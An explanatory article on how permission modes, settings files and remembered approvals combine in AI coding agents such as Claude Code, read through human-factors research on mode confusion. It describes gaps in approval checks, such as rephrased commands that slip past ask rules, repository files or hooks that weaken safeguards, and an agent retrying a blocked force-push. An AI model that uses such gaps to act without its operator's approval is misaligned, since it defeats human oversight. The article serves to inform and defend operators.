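# Hidden and persistent permission settings in AI coding agents

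## How a coding agent's permissions are set

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software using tools to read and edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and fetch web pages. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the Copilot agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Because these agents can delete files, publish code or send data elsewhere, each product has permission settings that determine which actions run immediately and which wait for a person's approval.

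The operator is the person who runs the agent and is responsible for what it does in a session. Operators choose some permissions during the session. Others come from files on disk, an answer the operator gave weeks ago, an employer's policy or the product's defaults, and these stay in effect whether or not the operator remembers them. The agent's permissions can change without the operator realizing it.

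### The model requests, the harness decides

The language model in an agent only produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, and a second program, the harness, reads the request and carries it out. Anthropic lists permission checks among the harness's jobs, along with file access and running commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run in which the model, told to "fix the failing tests", might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each tool use is a separate request, and the shell tool can run any command the operator could type in the same terminal.

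For each request, the harness can run the action, refuse it, or show a permission prompt, which is a question to the operator about whether to run it.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the conversation or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, influence what the model attempts but do not change what Claude Code allows. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking Claude in chat to switch to a stricter mode does not change the mode.

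Auto mode is a partial exception. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the operator and treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block a push. The harness doesn't store the instruction as a rule, and the classifier rereads the conversation at each check. The instruction can therefore be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

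A sandbox is a separate safeguard: it limits what a command can reach once it runs, whereas permissions decide whether the command runs unasked.

### One command, from request to decision

JavaScript developers type `npm test` to run a project's tests. Suppose the model requests that command in Claude Code, where the shell tool is called Bash.

The harness stores a set of permission rules. Each rule is a pattern that names a tool and usually some text to match, such as `Bash(npm test *)`, which matches `npm test` with or without further arguments. An allow rule lets matching actions run, an ask rule makes the harness prompt the user first, and a deny rule blocks them. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however broad it is. For example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if a narrower allow rule permits that command.

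Rules are one part of a longer sequence, which Anthropic sets out for developers who build their own programs on Claude Code:

1. Hooks run. A hook is a script that someone has attached to tool requests, and it can refuse `npm test` outright. If it approves the command, the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. A matching deny rule refuses the command, whatever the mode.
3. A matching ask rule sends the command to the operator.
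4. The permission mode applies. This is a session-wide setting that decides which kinds of action run without a prompt. The most permissive mode approves `npm test` here; the strictest interactive one passes it along.
5. A matching allow rule approves the command. The harness also lets through, with no rule at all, actions that need no approval, such as reading a project file or running `ls`. `npm test` is not one of these.
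6. If nothing has settled the matter, the question goes to the operator. (In a developer's own program, it goes to whatever code the developer wrote to answer it.)

With no rules in place and the session in Manual mode, `npm test` triggers a permission prompt. The prompt shows the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and four answers, two of which also affect later commands. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs it and saves an allow rule. "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which does not appear on every prompt, runs it and changes the session's mode. "No" refuses it and stops the agent's turn unless the operator adds a comment.

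If the operator picks "don't ask again", the harness matches the next request for `npm test` to the new allow rule at the fifth step and shows no prompt. The rule also covers some variants, including `timeout 30 npm test` and `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. It does not cover `npm test && git push`, because the harness splits a compound command and requires permission for each part. The harness matches only the text of the command, so the rule still applies if the project changes the script that `npm test` runs.

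### The modes of Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes. The table lists their names as of November 2026 and the settings-file value for each. The working folder is the folder where the operator started the agent.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | `npm test`, if no rule matches |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Manual (`default`) | Reads in the working folder and read-only shell commands | Prompt |
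| Accept edits (`acceptEdits`) | The same, plus file edits and common file commands (`mkdir`, `mv`, `rm` and others) in the working folder | Prompt |
| Plan (`plan`) | Reads, plus exploratory commands that the classifier approves; edits wait until the operator approves a plan | Classifier decides; prompt if auto mode is unavailable |
| Auto (`auto`) | Reads and edits in the working folder, plus whatever else the classifier approves | Classifier decides |
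| Don't ask (`dontAsk`) | Reads, read-only commands and actions that an allow rule matches; the harness refuses the rest | Refusal |
| Bypass permissions (`bypassPermissions`) | Almost everything | Runs |

"Almost" in the last row refers to a few exceptions. In bypass mode, an ask rule still produces a prompt, and by default so does a recognised attempt to delete the operator's home folder.

The permission mode also changes the effect of allow rules. They make no difference in bypass mode, since the harness approves nearly everything. When a session enters auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(*)` or `Bash(python*)`, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. Narrow rules like `Bash(npm test)` stay in force, and Anthropic's decision order for auto mode applies them before the classifier. If an operator saved that rule in Manual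 mode to avoid a permission prompt, the classifier won't check the command in auto mode.

Mode names can be misleading. The value `default` means Manual mode, although most interactive sessions no longer start in Manual. The harness does not enforce plan mode's block on edits if the operator started a terminal session with bypass permissions available. The model still has instructions to plan without editing files, but any edit it attempts will run without a prompt.

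Other products use much the same parts under different names. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three Copilot levels: Manual permissions, Assisted permissions (a language model judges each tool call) and Allow all. An "Always Allow" answer survives a restart, and an organisation can block levels by policy. Similar settings can behave differently across products, however. Setting a terminal command to `false` in Visual Studio Code makes the harness ask for approval before running it, whereas a Claude Code deny rule blocks it. The Codex preset Default Permissions lets the agent edit files in the workspace and run routine local commands, both of which need approval under Claude Code's `default`.

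### What the operator chooses now, and what acts without a choice

An operator can set permissions in three ways when starting or using the agent. The first is a launch flag, such as `claude --permission-mode plan`, which starts a session in plan mode. The second is pressing Shift+Tab during the session, which switches to the next mode and shows it in the status bar. The third is answering a prompt, including a request to approve a plan, where the first approval option is usually "Yes, and use auto mode".

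None of these fully determines the effective permissions, meaning what the agent may do without asking at a given moment, after the harness has combined all the settings. Two operators can sit in front of the same "manual mode on" indicator while `npm test` runs unasked for one of them and prompts the other. The difference comes from four sources that need no choice in the present:

- settings files
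- remembered approvals
- managed policies
- built-in defaults

Settings files are the most visible of these. Claude Code reads one personal file that covers every project on the machine, one file inside the project that a team shares, and one personal file for a single project; Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* has the full list. For example, a colleague might add an allow rule for `npm test` to the shared file and commit it to the project's repository. Everyone who copies the repository gets the rule, which takes effect once they accept a dialog that asks whether they trust the folder and lists the allow rules it would add. Later edits can take effect in the middle of a session because the harness watches the files and, as Anthropic notes, applies most changes without a restart.

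A remembered approval is an answer that the harness stores and applies later. If the operator chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test`, a new session a month later runs the tests without prompting, even in a different subfolder of the same repository. The harness saves the approval as an ordinary allow rule in the project's personal settings file, where it could be mistaken for a rule that someone wrote deliberately. How long "don't ask again" lasts depends on the action. According to a table in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, approval for a shell command is permanent within the project, while approval for file edits ends with the session.

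Administrators set managed policies. Anthropic ranks these above every other level of settings, except for a few security settings where a stricter value from a lower level still counts. Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An employee there who starts Claude Code with no flag gets auto mode without having chosen it, but can still switch modes with Shift+Tab. An administrator can also remove a mode altogether. If the policy disables auto mode, a session launched with `--permission-mode auto` starts in Manual instead.

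When no settings layer supplies a value, the product uses its built-in default. Claude Code used to start in a mode in which, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* put it, "every file write and bash command asks for approval." Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in auto mode. Version 2.1.283 extended that default to interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan and provider, with some exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

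After such an update, an operator who has never set a mode still types `claude` to start a session, but `npm test` now goes to the classifier and no prompt appears. Operators who had chosen another mode in their personal settings file keep it, though the harness may ask them once whether they want to switch. For the rest, a notice appears once, at the top of the first terminal session in which the new default applies. The update is an indirect mode change, one that the operator did not command at that moment, and an operator who overlooks the notice will wrongly believe that Claude Code still asks before it runs the tests.

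## What mode-confusion research predicts

An operator who still expects a prompt after the default has changed is in much the same position as a pilot who hasn't noticed that the autopilot changed modes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied the pilot's problem since the early 1990s. They call it mode confusion, which means acting on a false belief about what mode the machine is in.

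### How a system changes mode

The idea of mode confusion started with simple devices such as word processors. The psychologist Donald Norman observed that designers invite mistakes when something works "one way in one mode and another way in another mode." Someone who loses track of the mode gives a command that would have been right in the other mode. The mode on these devices changed only when the user switched it, so the error had no effect until the user did something.

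In *How in the world did I ever get into that mode?*, Sarter and Woods argued that this account no longer fitted automated cockpits. A modern flight management system can fly an aircraft from takeoff to landing, and its mode can change because the pilot pressed a button, because the aircraft reached an altitude that someone entered earlier, or because the software is keeping the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having touched anything, and the mistake may be failing to step in. Sarter and Woods used the term mode awareness for the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. They blamed failures of mode awareness on gaps in people's understanding of the system and on displays that make its state hard to read.

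Even a deliberate input can trigger a change the pilot doesn't expect. In the crash at Bangalore that Sarter and Woods describe, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously entered altitude. Within that range, the selection also activated OPEN DESCENT, a mode that put the engines at idle, and the crew found out 10 seconds before impact.

Nancy Leveson's research group used cases like these to develop a list of design features that engineers could look for before building a system. One is the indirect mode change. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, defines it as a change of mode by the automation "without any explicit command from the operator." The other five are ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and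 unintended side effects. The paper's example is a partly invented flight management system that levels the aircraft off if it descends too fast near a speed limit. A message about the speed limit appears, but the panel that normally announces the mode stays the same, so the pilot cannot tell that the system has entered a different mode.

The category has to be wider for coding agents. Rodriguez and colleagues had in mind changes made by software, but other people and the operator's own earlier actions can also change an agent's permissions. Sarter and Woods anticipated part of this when they noted that a system is harder to track if several people can change it without each other's consent.

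### An uncommanded mode change at Schiphol

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 approached Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with the left of its two radio altimeters wrongly showing a height of -8 feet (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The crew knew that this altimeter had problems. They were using the right-hand autopilot, which has its own altimeter, and their training suggested that this was enough to protect the automation from the fault. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, found that the pilots' manuals did not mention that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, takes its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot is flying.

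Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, leaving it too high, so the crew had to descend and slow down at the same time. They selected a descent mode, the engines went to idle as they wanted, and the display showed RETARD.

The 737 has two modes with that label. One is for descents and normally leads to a mode in which the autothrottle maintains the selected speed. The other, retard flare, is for the last moments of an automatic landing. It keeps the engines at idle and does not maintain speed. It normally engages below 27 feet, according to FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut*. At about 2,000 feet, the false height reading, the flap position and the start of the descent together met the conditions for retard flare.

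For 70 seconds the aircraft did what the crew expected, but then it kept slowing down when it should have stopped. Its speed fell below 144 knots at 750 feet, according to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), while the crew were, by Dekker's account, completing the landing checklist. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off 24 seconds later at 460 feet. The crew could not recover, and the crash killed nine people and injured 120.

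Investigators judged the crew's role differently. FlightGlobal reports the Safety Board's finding that the approach was not stabilised at 1,000 feet, while Dekker saw no persuasive basis for calling it rushed. But the crew could not have determined from the autothrottle's display which RETARD mode they were in, and the captain had close to 11,000 hours on the 737. Dekker's explanation is that they had to notice a non-event, which he argues is very hard for people, especially when the system has so far behaved as they expected.

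To detect the change, the operator would also have to notice that a permission prompt did not appear, even though the tests are running as they wanted. The indicator may not help, since "manual mode on" can mean quite different effective permissions, much as RETARD stood for two modes.

### Comparing the machine with the user's picture of it

A more formal branch of the research models both the machine and the user's understanding of it as sets of states and transitions, then searches for places where the two models differ. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applies this method to the aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Pulling back on the control column stopped the trim motor if the autopilot was wrongly trimming the nose down, but not if a program called MCAS was doing it. The designers could predict both outcomes, but the aircraft's response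 looked random to a pilot who couldn't tell which program was active.

*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) turns the comparison into a mathematical definition of mode confusion. Roughly, a user is confused if the machine, as the user perceives it, can do something that the user's mental model rules out, or can fail to do something that the model requires. Only differences that matter for safety count. The test is one-directional, so someone who knows that either of two things might happen is not confused when one of them does.

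They also give a small example in which the machine has four states and the user's model has three. The second input puts the machine into the state the user doesn't know about, so the user's belief about its state is now wrong, but the outputs match the user's expectations until the fourth input.

This way of thinking gives a precise meaning to a stale belief about permissions. Let E(t) be the set of actions that the agent may take without asking at time t, and let B(t) be the set that the operator believes it may take. The operator has a stale belief about an action if:

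- at some earlier time, E and B agreed about that action
- the operator's belief about it has not changed since
- E and B now disagree about it.

The Turkish Airlines crew held one stale belief, that the autothrottle would maintain their speed. They also believed that the altimeter fault could not affect the autothrottle, which was never true but explains why they weren't looking for a change. Coding operators can also hold beliefs that were never true, for instance by assuming that a setting works the same way in two products.

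A direct choice updates both E and B. When an operator presses Shift+Tab to go from Manual to accept-edits mode, the agent may now edit files in the working folder and the operator knows it. An indirect change updates only E. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) makes almost the same distinction in a diagram with one token for the autopilot's state and another for the pilot's awareness of it. A pilot's action moves both tokens, but a transition that is hidden, or that the system announces and the pilot misses, moves only the autopilot's. In a simulator, eight of ten pilots failed to notice the first conflict the diagram had identified.

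The scheme simplifies in two places. A direct choice can change E by more than the operator realises, as when a "don't ask again" answer also covers variants of the command. In auto mode, E depends on future classifier verdicts, so no operator could list everything in E. A sensible B would include some "I don't know", which Bredereke and Lankenau would not count as confusion.

### Two directions of error

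In a permissive error, E contains actions that are not in B, so the agent may do more than the operator believes. The operator then loses a check they were relying on. For example, an operator who expects to be asked before a database migration may give a loose instruction, planning to review the command before it runs, but the agent runs it without asking. If the action is harmless, the operator may never find out.

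In a restrictive error, B contains actions that are not in E. This mostly wastes time. For example, a user starts a long task, leaves for lunch and returns to find the agent waiting for approval of its second command. In "don't ask" mode, the harness blocks the action, and the job may be left incomplete.

Operators tend to correct restrictive errors because an unexpected prompt or refusal shows them that their belief was wrong, but a permissive error produces no such signal. One change can cause both errors. If a session starts in auto mode when the operator expected Manual, `npm test` can run without a prompt, while a script that a saved `Bash(python*)` rule used to approve goes to the classifier, which may block it.

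### A change within a session

Auto mode's fallback shows how a system can change E by itself. Suppose the agent tries to force-push, overwriting the history of a shared branch, and the classifier blocks it. The agent tries two variations, and the classifier blocks those too. After three blocks in a row, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to showing permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the same thing happens after 20 blocks in total. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total carries on through the session and resets only when reaching 20 triggers a pause. Operators cannot change either threshold.

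The pause is an indirect mode change in the restrictive direction, and the prompt makes it visible. The return to auto mode, which happens when the operator approves the prompted action, is easier to miss. The operator may have meant only to allow that one command. If they took the prompt to mean that the session was back in Manual mode, they will expect another prompt before the next command, but the classifier will handle that command instead. Their approval has then widened E more than they intended, which Leveson's group would call an unintended side effect.

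All of this can happen within minutes, while the operator is following the task and may remember what the agent was trying to do. The operator has none of that context for changes between sessions. An update may install overnight, or a colleague's rule may arrive with the latest copy of the project. B stays as it was when the operator last closed the program, while E may change several times, and the operator encounters only the combined result.

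### Tracing an unsafe instruction to a wrong belief

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* presents System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a technique for analysing hazards. It covers causes of accidents beyond component failure. The analyst starts with a loss to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and identifies commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. The analyst then asks why a controller would give such a command. Often the reason is a flaw in the controller's process model, which is its picture of the system's current state and how the system behaves. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the model may have been incorrect or incomplete from the start, or bad feedback may have kept it from following the real state.

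In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted this analysis method to systems that people and automation control together, using the Boeing 777 autopilot as their example. They aimed to find sources of mode confusion and write requirements that remove them.

The same reasoning applies to a coding agent, where the loss might be unfinished code reaching a project's main branch. An operator types "fix the failing tests and get this ready to ship" and leaves the desk. In Manual mode this instruction is safe, since a push would wait for approval. In auto mode it is unsafe, because the classifier by default allows pushes to any ordinary branch of the repository, including the main one, provided the content passes its other checks. The operator gave the instruction because, in their process model, the agent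 was still in Manual mode.

The next step in STPA is to examine the feedback. Claude Code announced the new default in an earlier session, and the status bar reads "auto mode on". Neither changed the operator's belief, so an analyst might require the harness to get the operator's acknowledgement of a new default before it accepts the first instruction. If the cause were a saved allow rule for `git push` in a Manual session, there would still be no component failure, but the status bar would have shown nothing unusual, so the analyst would need a different requirement.

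An analysis like this identifies sequences of actions that could lead to an accident, but it cannot measure how often people follow them. Rodriguez and colleagues leave it to human-factors experts to judge whether a potential confusion found this way is a real problem.

### How far the cockpit comparison holds

Research on pilots may well not transfer to people who run coding agents. Much of it concerns attention under pressure. Sarter and Woods found that coordination with the automation broke down mainly in unusual, time-critical situations such as an aborted takeoff. Someone running a coding agent can usually stop it and read the settings file. An aircraft's active mode also affects the flight continuously, whereas a stored rule for `npm test` does nothing until the model requests that command. Developers can also reverse many of an agent's file changes with version control.

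Pilots need some belief about the current mode to do their job, but an operator who approved forty commands over the winter may have no belief about most of those approvals. A theory of mistaken beliefs explains less when the operator has no belief that could become outdated.

A long delay can make an error harder to catch. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) describe a case from Degani's own driving. He set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator when the road cleared. About 10 miles later, he lifted his foot on an exit ramp, having forgotten the setting. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control took over and drove it into an empty intersection. The car had no indicator to show that the system was engaged, and the switches looked the same whether or not a speed was set. Andre and Degani conclude that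 even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have predicted this without remembering having set the speed.

A remembered approval works in a similar way, but over months instead of miles. Barshi and colleagues note that a user's model of a system can decay with time and lack of recent experience. Airlines counter this with recurrent training. Someone who picked "don't ask again" in March has probably not thought about it since, and if the rule hasn't matched anything in the meantime, nothing has reminded them.

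Flight guidance systems have something like a dormant rule. A pilot can arm a mode so that it becomes active once a condition is met, but the system is designed to show armed modes on the main flight display. Claude Code's mode indicator doesn't list stored allow rules. Defaults are a problem even in aviation. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, studied a system whose default roll mode becomes active when another mode ends, without the pilot selecting it directly. They began with nineteen known ways into that mode and used software to find two more, which people familiar with the specification had overlooked.

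Joshi and colleagues also cite figures on how common mode problems are among pilots. One study found 184 incidents in a NASA reporting system that involved poor mode awareness, and in an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, 61% agreed that the automation still took them by surprise. Training and experience therefore don't remove the problem. These figures don't measure how often it occurs with coding agents, where the operators, the stakes and the kinds of change are all different.

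Comparing the machine with the operator's mental model also works well for coding agents, since it requires only a system with states and a person with beliefs about them. Overloaded attention explains errors with auto mode's fallback better than errors with stored rules, where forgetting probably matters more than workload. If that is right, permissive errors should last longer than restrictive ones and should be most common for rules that operators saved long ago and have rarely used since. A clearer mode indicator would help little with those rules, because the mode has not changed.

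## Product documentation: how settings files combine

Claude Code's mode indicator doesn't show stored rules, so an operator has to work out the effective permissions from the settings files. Anthropic documents one procedure for combining settings that hold a single value and another for combining lists of permission rules. When two files conflict, which file takes precedence can depend on which procedure applies.

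### Single values and lists of rules

A settings layer is one of the places a setting can come from. Claude Code has five, and for a single value, such as the starting mode, it goes down this list and takes the first value it finds:

1. Managed policy, which an organisation deploys to its members
2. The command line, meaning settings passed with `--settings` for one session
3. The local file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, which holds one person's settings for one project, including their "don't ask again" answers
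4. The project file, `.claude/settings.json`, which a team shares through version control
5. The user file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, which covers all of one person's projects

A team's choice therefore overrides a member's general preference, and the member can override the team in the local file.

Permission rules work differently. Claude Code pools the rules from all five layers before testing them in the usual order of deny, ask, allow, so it doesn't matter which layer a rule came from. In Manual mode, with no hooks, the two procedures look like this:

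```
value(key):
    for layer in managed, command line, local, project, user:
        if layer sets key: return that value
    return the built-in default

decide(command):
    rules = the rules from all five layers
    if any deny rule matches:    refuse
    if any ask rule matches:     prompt
    if any allow rule matches:   run
    if the command is read-only: run
    otherwise:                   prompt
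```

A compound command such as `npm test && git push` needs permission for both parts, and a deny or ask rule applies if it matches either part.

Because the lists are pooled, a file can add rules but can't remove another file's. A user can override the team's choice of language model in their local file, but they can't cancel the team's ask rule there. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice covers people who chose "don't ask again" and still get prompts, which suggests that some users expect the local file to override the team's rules.

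A few single-value settings also depart from the usual order, generally so that the stricter value applies. For example, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` stops the agent's file tools from reading outside the project. According to Anthropic's settings reference, `true` in any file turns the block on, even if another file sets it to `false`.

### Three files and four commands

Suppose an operator has these rules for shell commands. There is no managed policy, the operator has accepted the project's trust dialog, and the session is in Manual mode in the repository's top folder.

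| File | Deny | Ask | Allow |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| User | `npm publish *` | | `git push *` |
| Project | | `git push *` | `npm test *`, `npm publish --dry-run` |
| Local | | | `git push origin docs`, `npm run lint *` |

The next table compares what would happen if each file were the only one with what happens when Claude Code combines them.

| Command | User file alone | Project file alone | Local file alone | Combined | Deciding file |
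| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| `npm test` | Prompt | Run | Prompt | Run | Project |
| `git push origin docs` | Run | Prompt | Run | Prompt | Project |
| `npm publish --dry-run` | Refuse | Run | Prompt | Refuse | User |
| `npm test && npm run lint` | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Run | Project and local |

The dry run shows that the ranking of layers matters little for rules. The user file is the lowest layer, but its broad deny rule still overrides the project's allow rule for the exact command.

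In the last row, someone who read only one of the files would wrongly expect the compound command to trigger a prompt. The project file permits the tests and the local file permits the lint check, so the command runs without a prompt only when the two files are combined. The result is harmless here, and an operator who knew that both parts ran without a prompt could have guessed it.

The push is more worrying. The operator has two allow rules that would let it run, but the project's ask rule overrides both. If a colleague deletes that ask rule, the operator's agent can push to any branch without a prompt, while a team member with no allow rules of their own would still be prompted. The colleague can't foresee this from the project file, because the allow rules are on other people's machines.

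These outcomes also depend on how the model writes the command. `git -C . push origin docs` does the same thing as the second command, but none of the push rules match it. It still causes a prompt in Manual mode, because no rule allows it, but in bypass mode it would run despite the ask rule. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a shell command covers the form of the command that Claude usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program.

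### A project setting that displaces the user's choice

The starting mode is a single value, so the value from the highest layer that sets it should apply. The two most permissive modes, auto and bypass, are exceptions. A project or local file can't put a session into either one, which stops a downloaded repository from setting them for whoever opens it.

Anthropic explained in its September 2026 documentation that if a project or local file sets `auto`, Claude Code ignores the value and uses the built-in default, not the setting in the user file.

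Consider someone on the Pro plan in September who had chosen Manual mode in their user file. They open a terminal session in a project whose shared file sets `auto`:

1. They pass no launch flag, so Claude Code looks for a mode in the settings files.
2. The project file outranks the user file, so Claude Code takes `auto`.
3. It rejects that value because it came from a project file.
4. It doesn't go back to the user file. It goes on to the built-in default, which was auto mode on the Pro plan, partly because Anthropic had found that users approve 97% of prompts.

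The session starts in auto mode. The project file wasn't allowed to select that mode, but it kept the user's own choice from taking effect. In September, the same files started a session in Manual mode on an Enterprise plan, because that was the built-in default.

Anthropic's page of late November 2026 still has the rule. It affects many more people now that version 2.1.283 has extended the auto default to every plan. For a user who has chosen Manual, the November rules give these results when auto mode is available and the organisation has no special configuration:

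| Mode in the project file | Mode the terminal session starts in |
| :-- | :-- |
| None | Manual, from the user file |
| `acceptEdits` | Accept edits, from the project file |
| `auto` | Auto, from the built-in default |
| `bypassPermissions` | Manual, because Claude Code rejects the value and falls back to Manual |

The more dangerous value has the safer fallback. Anthropic promises that people who chose another mode will keep it, but only if no other settings file sets a mode.

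These conclusions follow from the documented rules, not from a test of the program. According to a troubleshooting note on the same page, people whose `auto` setting leaves them in Manual, with no error, should check whether they put it in a project or local file. This fits badly with the conclusions above, because that symptom should now be rare with auto as the built-in default. The note may be older than the new default, but trying the two files together would settle the question.

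An operator can make sure sessions start in Manual mode by setting `defaultMode` to `default` in the local settings file, which overrides the project file, or by using a launch flag. The VS Code extension doesn't read project files when it picks a starting mode, so the same person could start in Manual mode there and in auto mode in the terminal.

### The same path in different files

In a file rule such as `Read(/secrets/**)`, the leading slash stands for a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule, not for the top of the file system.

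In a project file, a deny rule with that pattern protects the `secrets` folder in the folder where the session is working. Anthropic explains that in the user file, the same line protects `~/.claude/secrets` instead. Someone who moves the rule to their user file to cover all their projects therefore leaves the `secrets` folders in those projects unprotected. They need a path that starts with `//` for an absolute location, or `~/` for one in their home folder.

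Claude Code usually stores the local settings file at the top of the repository, but interprets its paths relative to the folder where the session is working. The same rule can therefore cover different code in different sessions. If the file has an allow rule for `Edit(/src/**)`, a session started in `packages/api` may edit `packages/api/src` without asking, and a session started in `packages/web` may edit `packages/web/src`.

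In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation described the single slash as relative to the project root and did not mention the file that held the rule. If the program changed along with its description, an operator who learned this then could now be mistaken.

Even a pattern without a leading slash can have two meanings. `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly under the current folder when it is an allow rule, but every folder called `src` at any depth below when it is a deny rule. This difference is protective because a misunderstanding is more likely to cause an unexpected refusal than an unexpected edit.

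Pooling has an exception here too. A deny pattern beginning with `!` exempts files only from earlier deny rules in the same source, so a project can't use one to expose a file that the user's own rules protect.

### Changes while a session is running

Most edits to settings files, including changes to permission rules, take effect in sessions already in progress. A project settings file created during a session also takes effect in that session. Because the project file is part of the repository, switching branches or pulling a colleague's latest work can replace it. The starting mode applies only to new sessions, so the status bar can stay the same while the permission rules change.

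Anthropic notes that an operator can set up a hook that runs when Claude Code detects a changed settings file. The hook could produce a warning, but only if someone writes it to do so.

The operator can also move a running session to another folder with the `/cd` command. The conversation continues, but Claude Code replaces the old project's settings, including its permission rules and hooks, with those of the new one. If the operator had told the agent to push its work when finished, relying on the old project's ask rule for a last check, the instruction would remain in the conversation after the move but the ask rule would no longer apply. Before version 2.1.246, the new folder's rules didn't apply until the operator resumed the session, so experienced users may still expect that behaviour.

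The model can't use `/cd` itself. If the operator uses it to move to a folder they haven't trusted, a dialog shows what that folder's settings would activate. By contrast, `/add-dir` gives the agent access to the files in the added folder, but Claude Code keeps using the original project's permission rules, so a deny rule in the added folder's own settings file doesn't protect its contents.

Claude Code looks for the project file only in the folder where a session starts, not in the folders above it. On macOS and Linux, however, it normally reads the local file from the top of the repository. An operator who starts in a subfolder without its own settings file therefore loses the team's rules but keeps their personal approvals.

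In the earlier example, that changes three of the four results. `npm test` and the compound command now cause a prompt because the project's allow rule is missing. `git push origin docs` runs without a prompt because the project's ask rule is missing. Only the dry run has the same outcome. Nobody has edited a rule or changed the mode, and an operator who usually works from the top folder would have little reason to expect the push to run without a prompt.

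### Workspace trust

Anyone can publish a repository with allow rules in its settings file, so Claude Code does not apply a project's allow rules until the operator accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. Deny and ask rules take effect immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

The dialog lists the allow rules and any extra folders the project would open to the agent. Accepting it inside a repository covers the whole repository, except for other repositories nested within it. Outside a repository, acceptance applies to the folder where the session started. It also covers subfolders for some purposes, but it doesn't activate allow rules in the subfolders' own project files. If the operator starts in their home folder, acceptance lasts only for that session.

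Anthropic describes trust as attached to a location, not to the list of rules the operator saw, so a colleague could add an allow rule months later and have it take effect in a folder the operator already trusts, perhaps during a session. The dialog protects well against a hostile repository when the operator first opens it, but much less against gradual changes in a familiar one.

The local file normally needs no such approval because it holds the operator's own choices. An attacker could try to exploit this by committing a file with that name, so Claude Code checks whether version control tracks the file and, if it does, treats it like a project file.

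Programs and scripts can use `claude -p` or Anthropic's software development kit to run Claude Code without a person present. These runs never show the dialog. In a fresh copy of a repository, Claude Code skips the project's allow rules and prints a warning. An automated job in Manual mode may then fail at `npm test`, because the command hasn't been approved and nobody is there to answer a prompt.

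That error is restrictive, but non-interactive runs can also be more permissive than they look. Anthropic advises turning off hooks before using `claude -p` in a repository you didn't write, which implies that the repository's hooks can run there without the dialog. Anthropic adds that turning hooks off in the user file isn't enough, because the project file outranks it and can turn them back on. A hook is itself a program, so running one may matter more than applying any allow rule that Claude Code held back.

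If a settings file is damaged, Claude Code reports the problem at the start of an interactive session and lets the operator fix the file. A `claude -p` run usually skips the broken file and continues, so a misplaced comma that makes the project file unreadable can leave the run without that file's deny rules.

### Other products

Other coding agents also combine personal and project settings, but they resolve conflicts differently. The details below are from late 2025 and early 2026 and may have changed since.

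OpenAI's documentation for Codex gave command-line options the highest precedence, followed by project settings, user settings and system-wide settings. When several command rules matched, the most restrictive one applied, as in Claude Code. Codex skipped an untrusted project's configuration altogether, whereas Claude Code applies the project's restrictive rules and holds back only the permissive ones.

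In Visual Studio Code, which hosts Copilot, workspace settings override the user's own. According to Microsoft's documentation, the editor merges settings made up of named entries. The list of terminal commands to approve automatically is one such setting, so if both files have an entry for the same command, the workspace's value should replace the user's. A project could then automatically approve a command that the user had chosen not to approve automatically, whereas a project can't override a deny rule in Claude Code. Visual Studio Code disables agents in workspaces the user hasn't trusted.

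Cursor's command-line agent read permissions from one global file and one project file, and deny rules took priority over allow rules. Claude Code worked similarly.

Google's Gemini CLI gave command-line arguments the highest priority, followed by the administrator's system file, project settings and user settings. In Claude Code, by contrast, managed policy outranks the command line. Gemini CLI's trust feature ignored project settings in untrusted folders and suspended the user's own automatic approvals there, so every tool use needed confirmation.

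Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a setting that approved every tool action automatically. The editor read that setting only from the user's global settings file. A comment in the source code explained that an attacker could otherwise commit a change to a project's settings, persuade the user to switch branches, and so disable the agent's safety checks.

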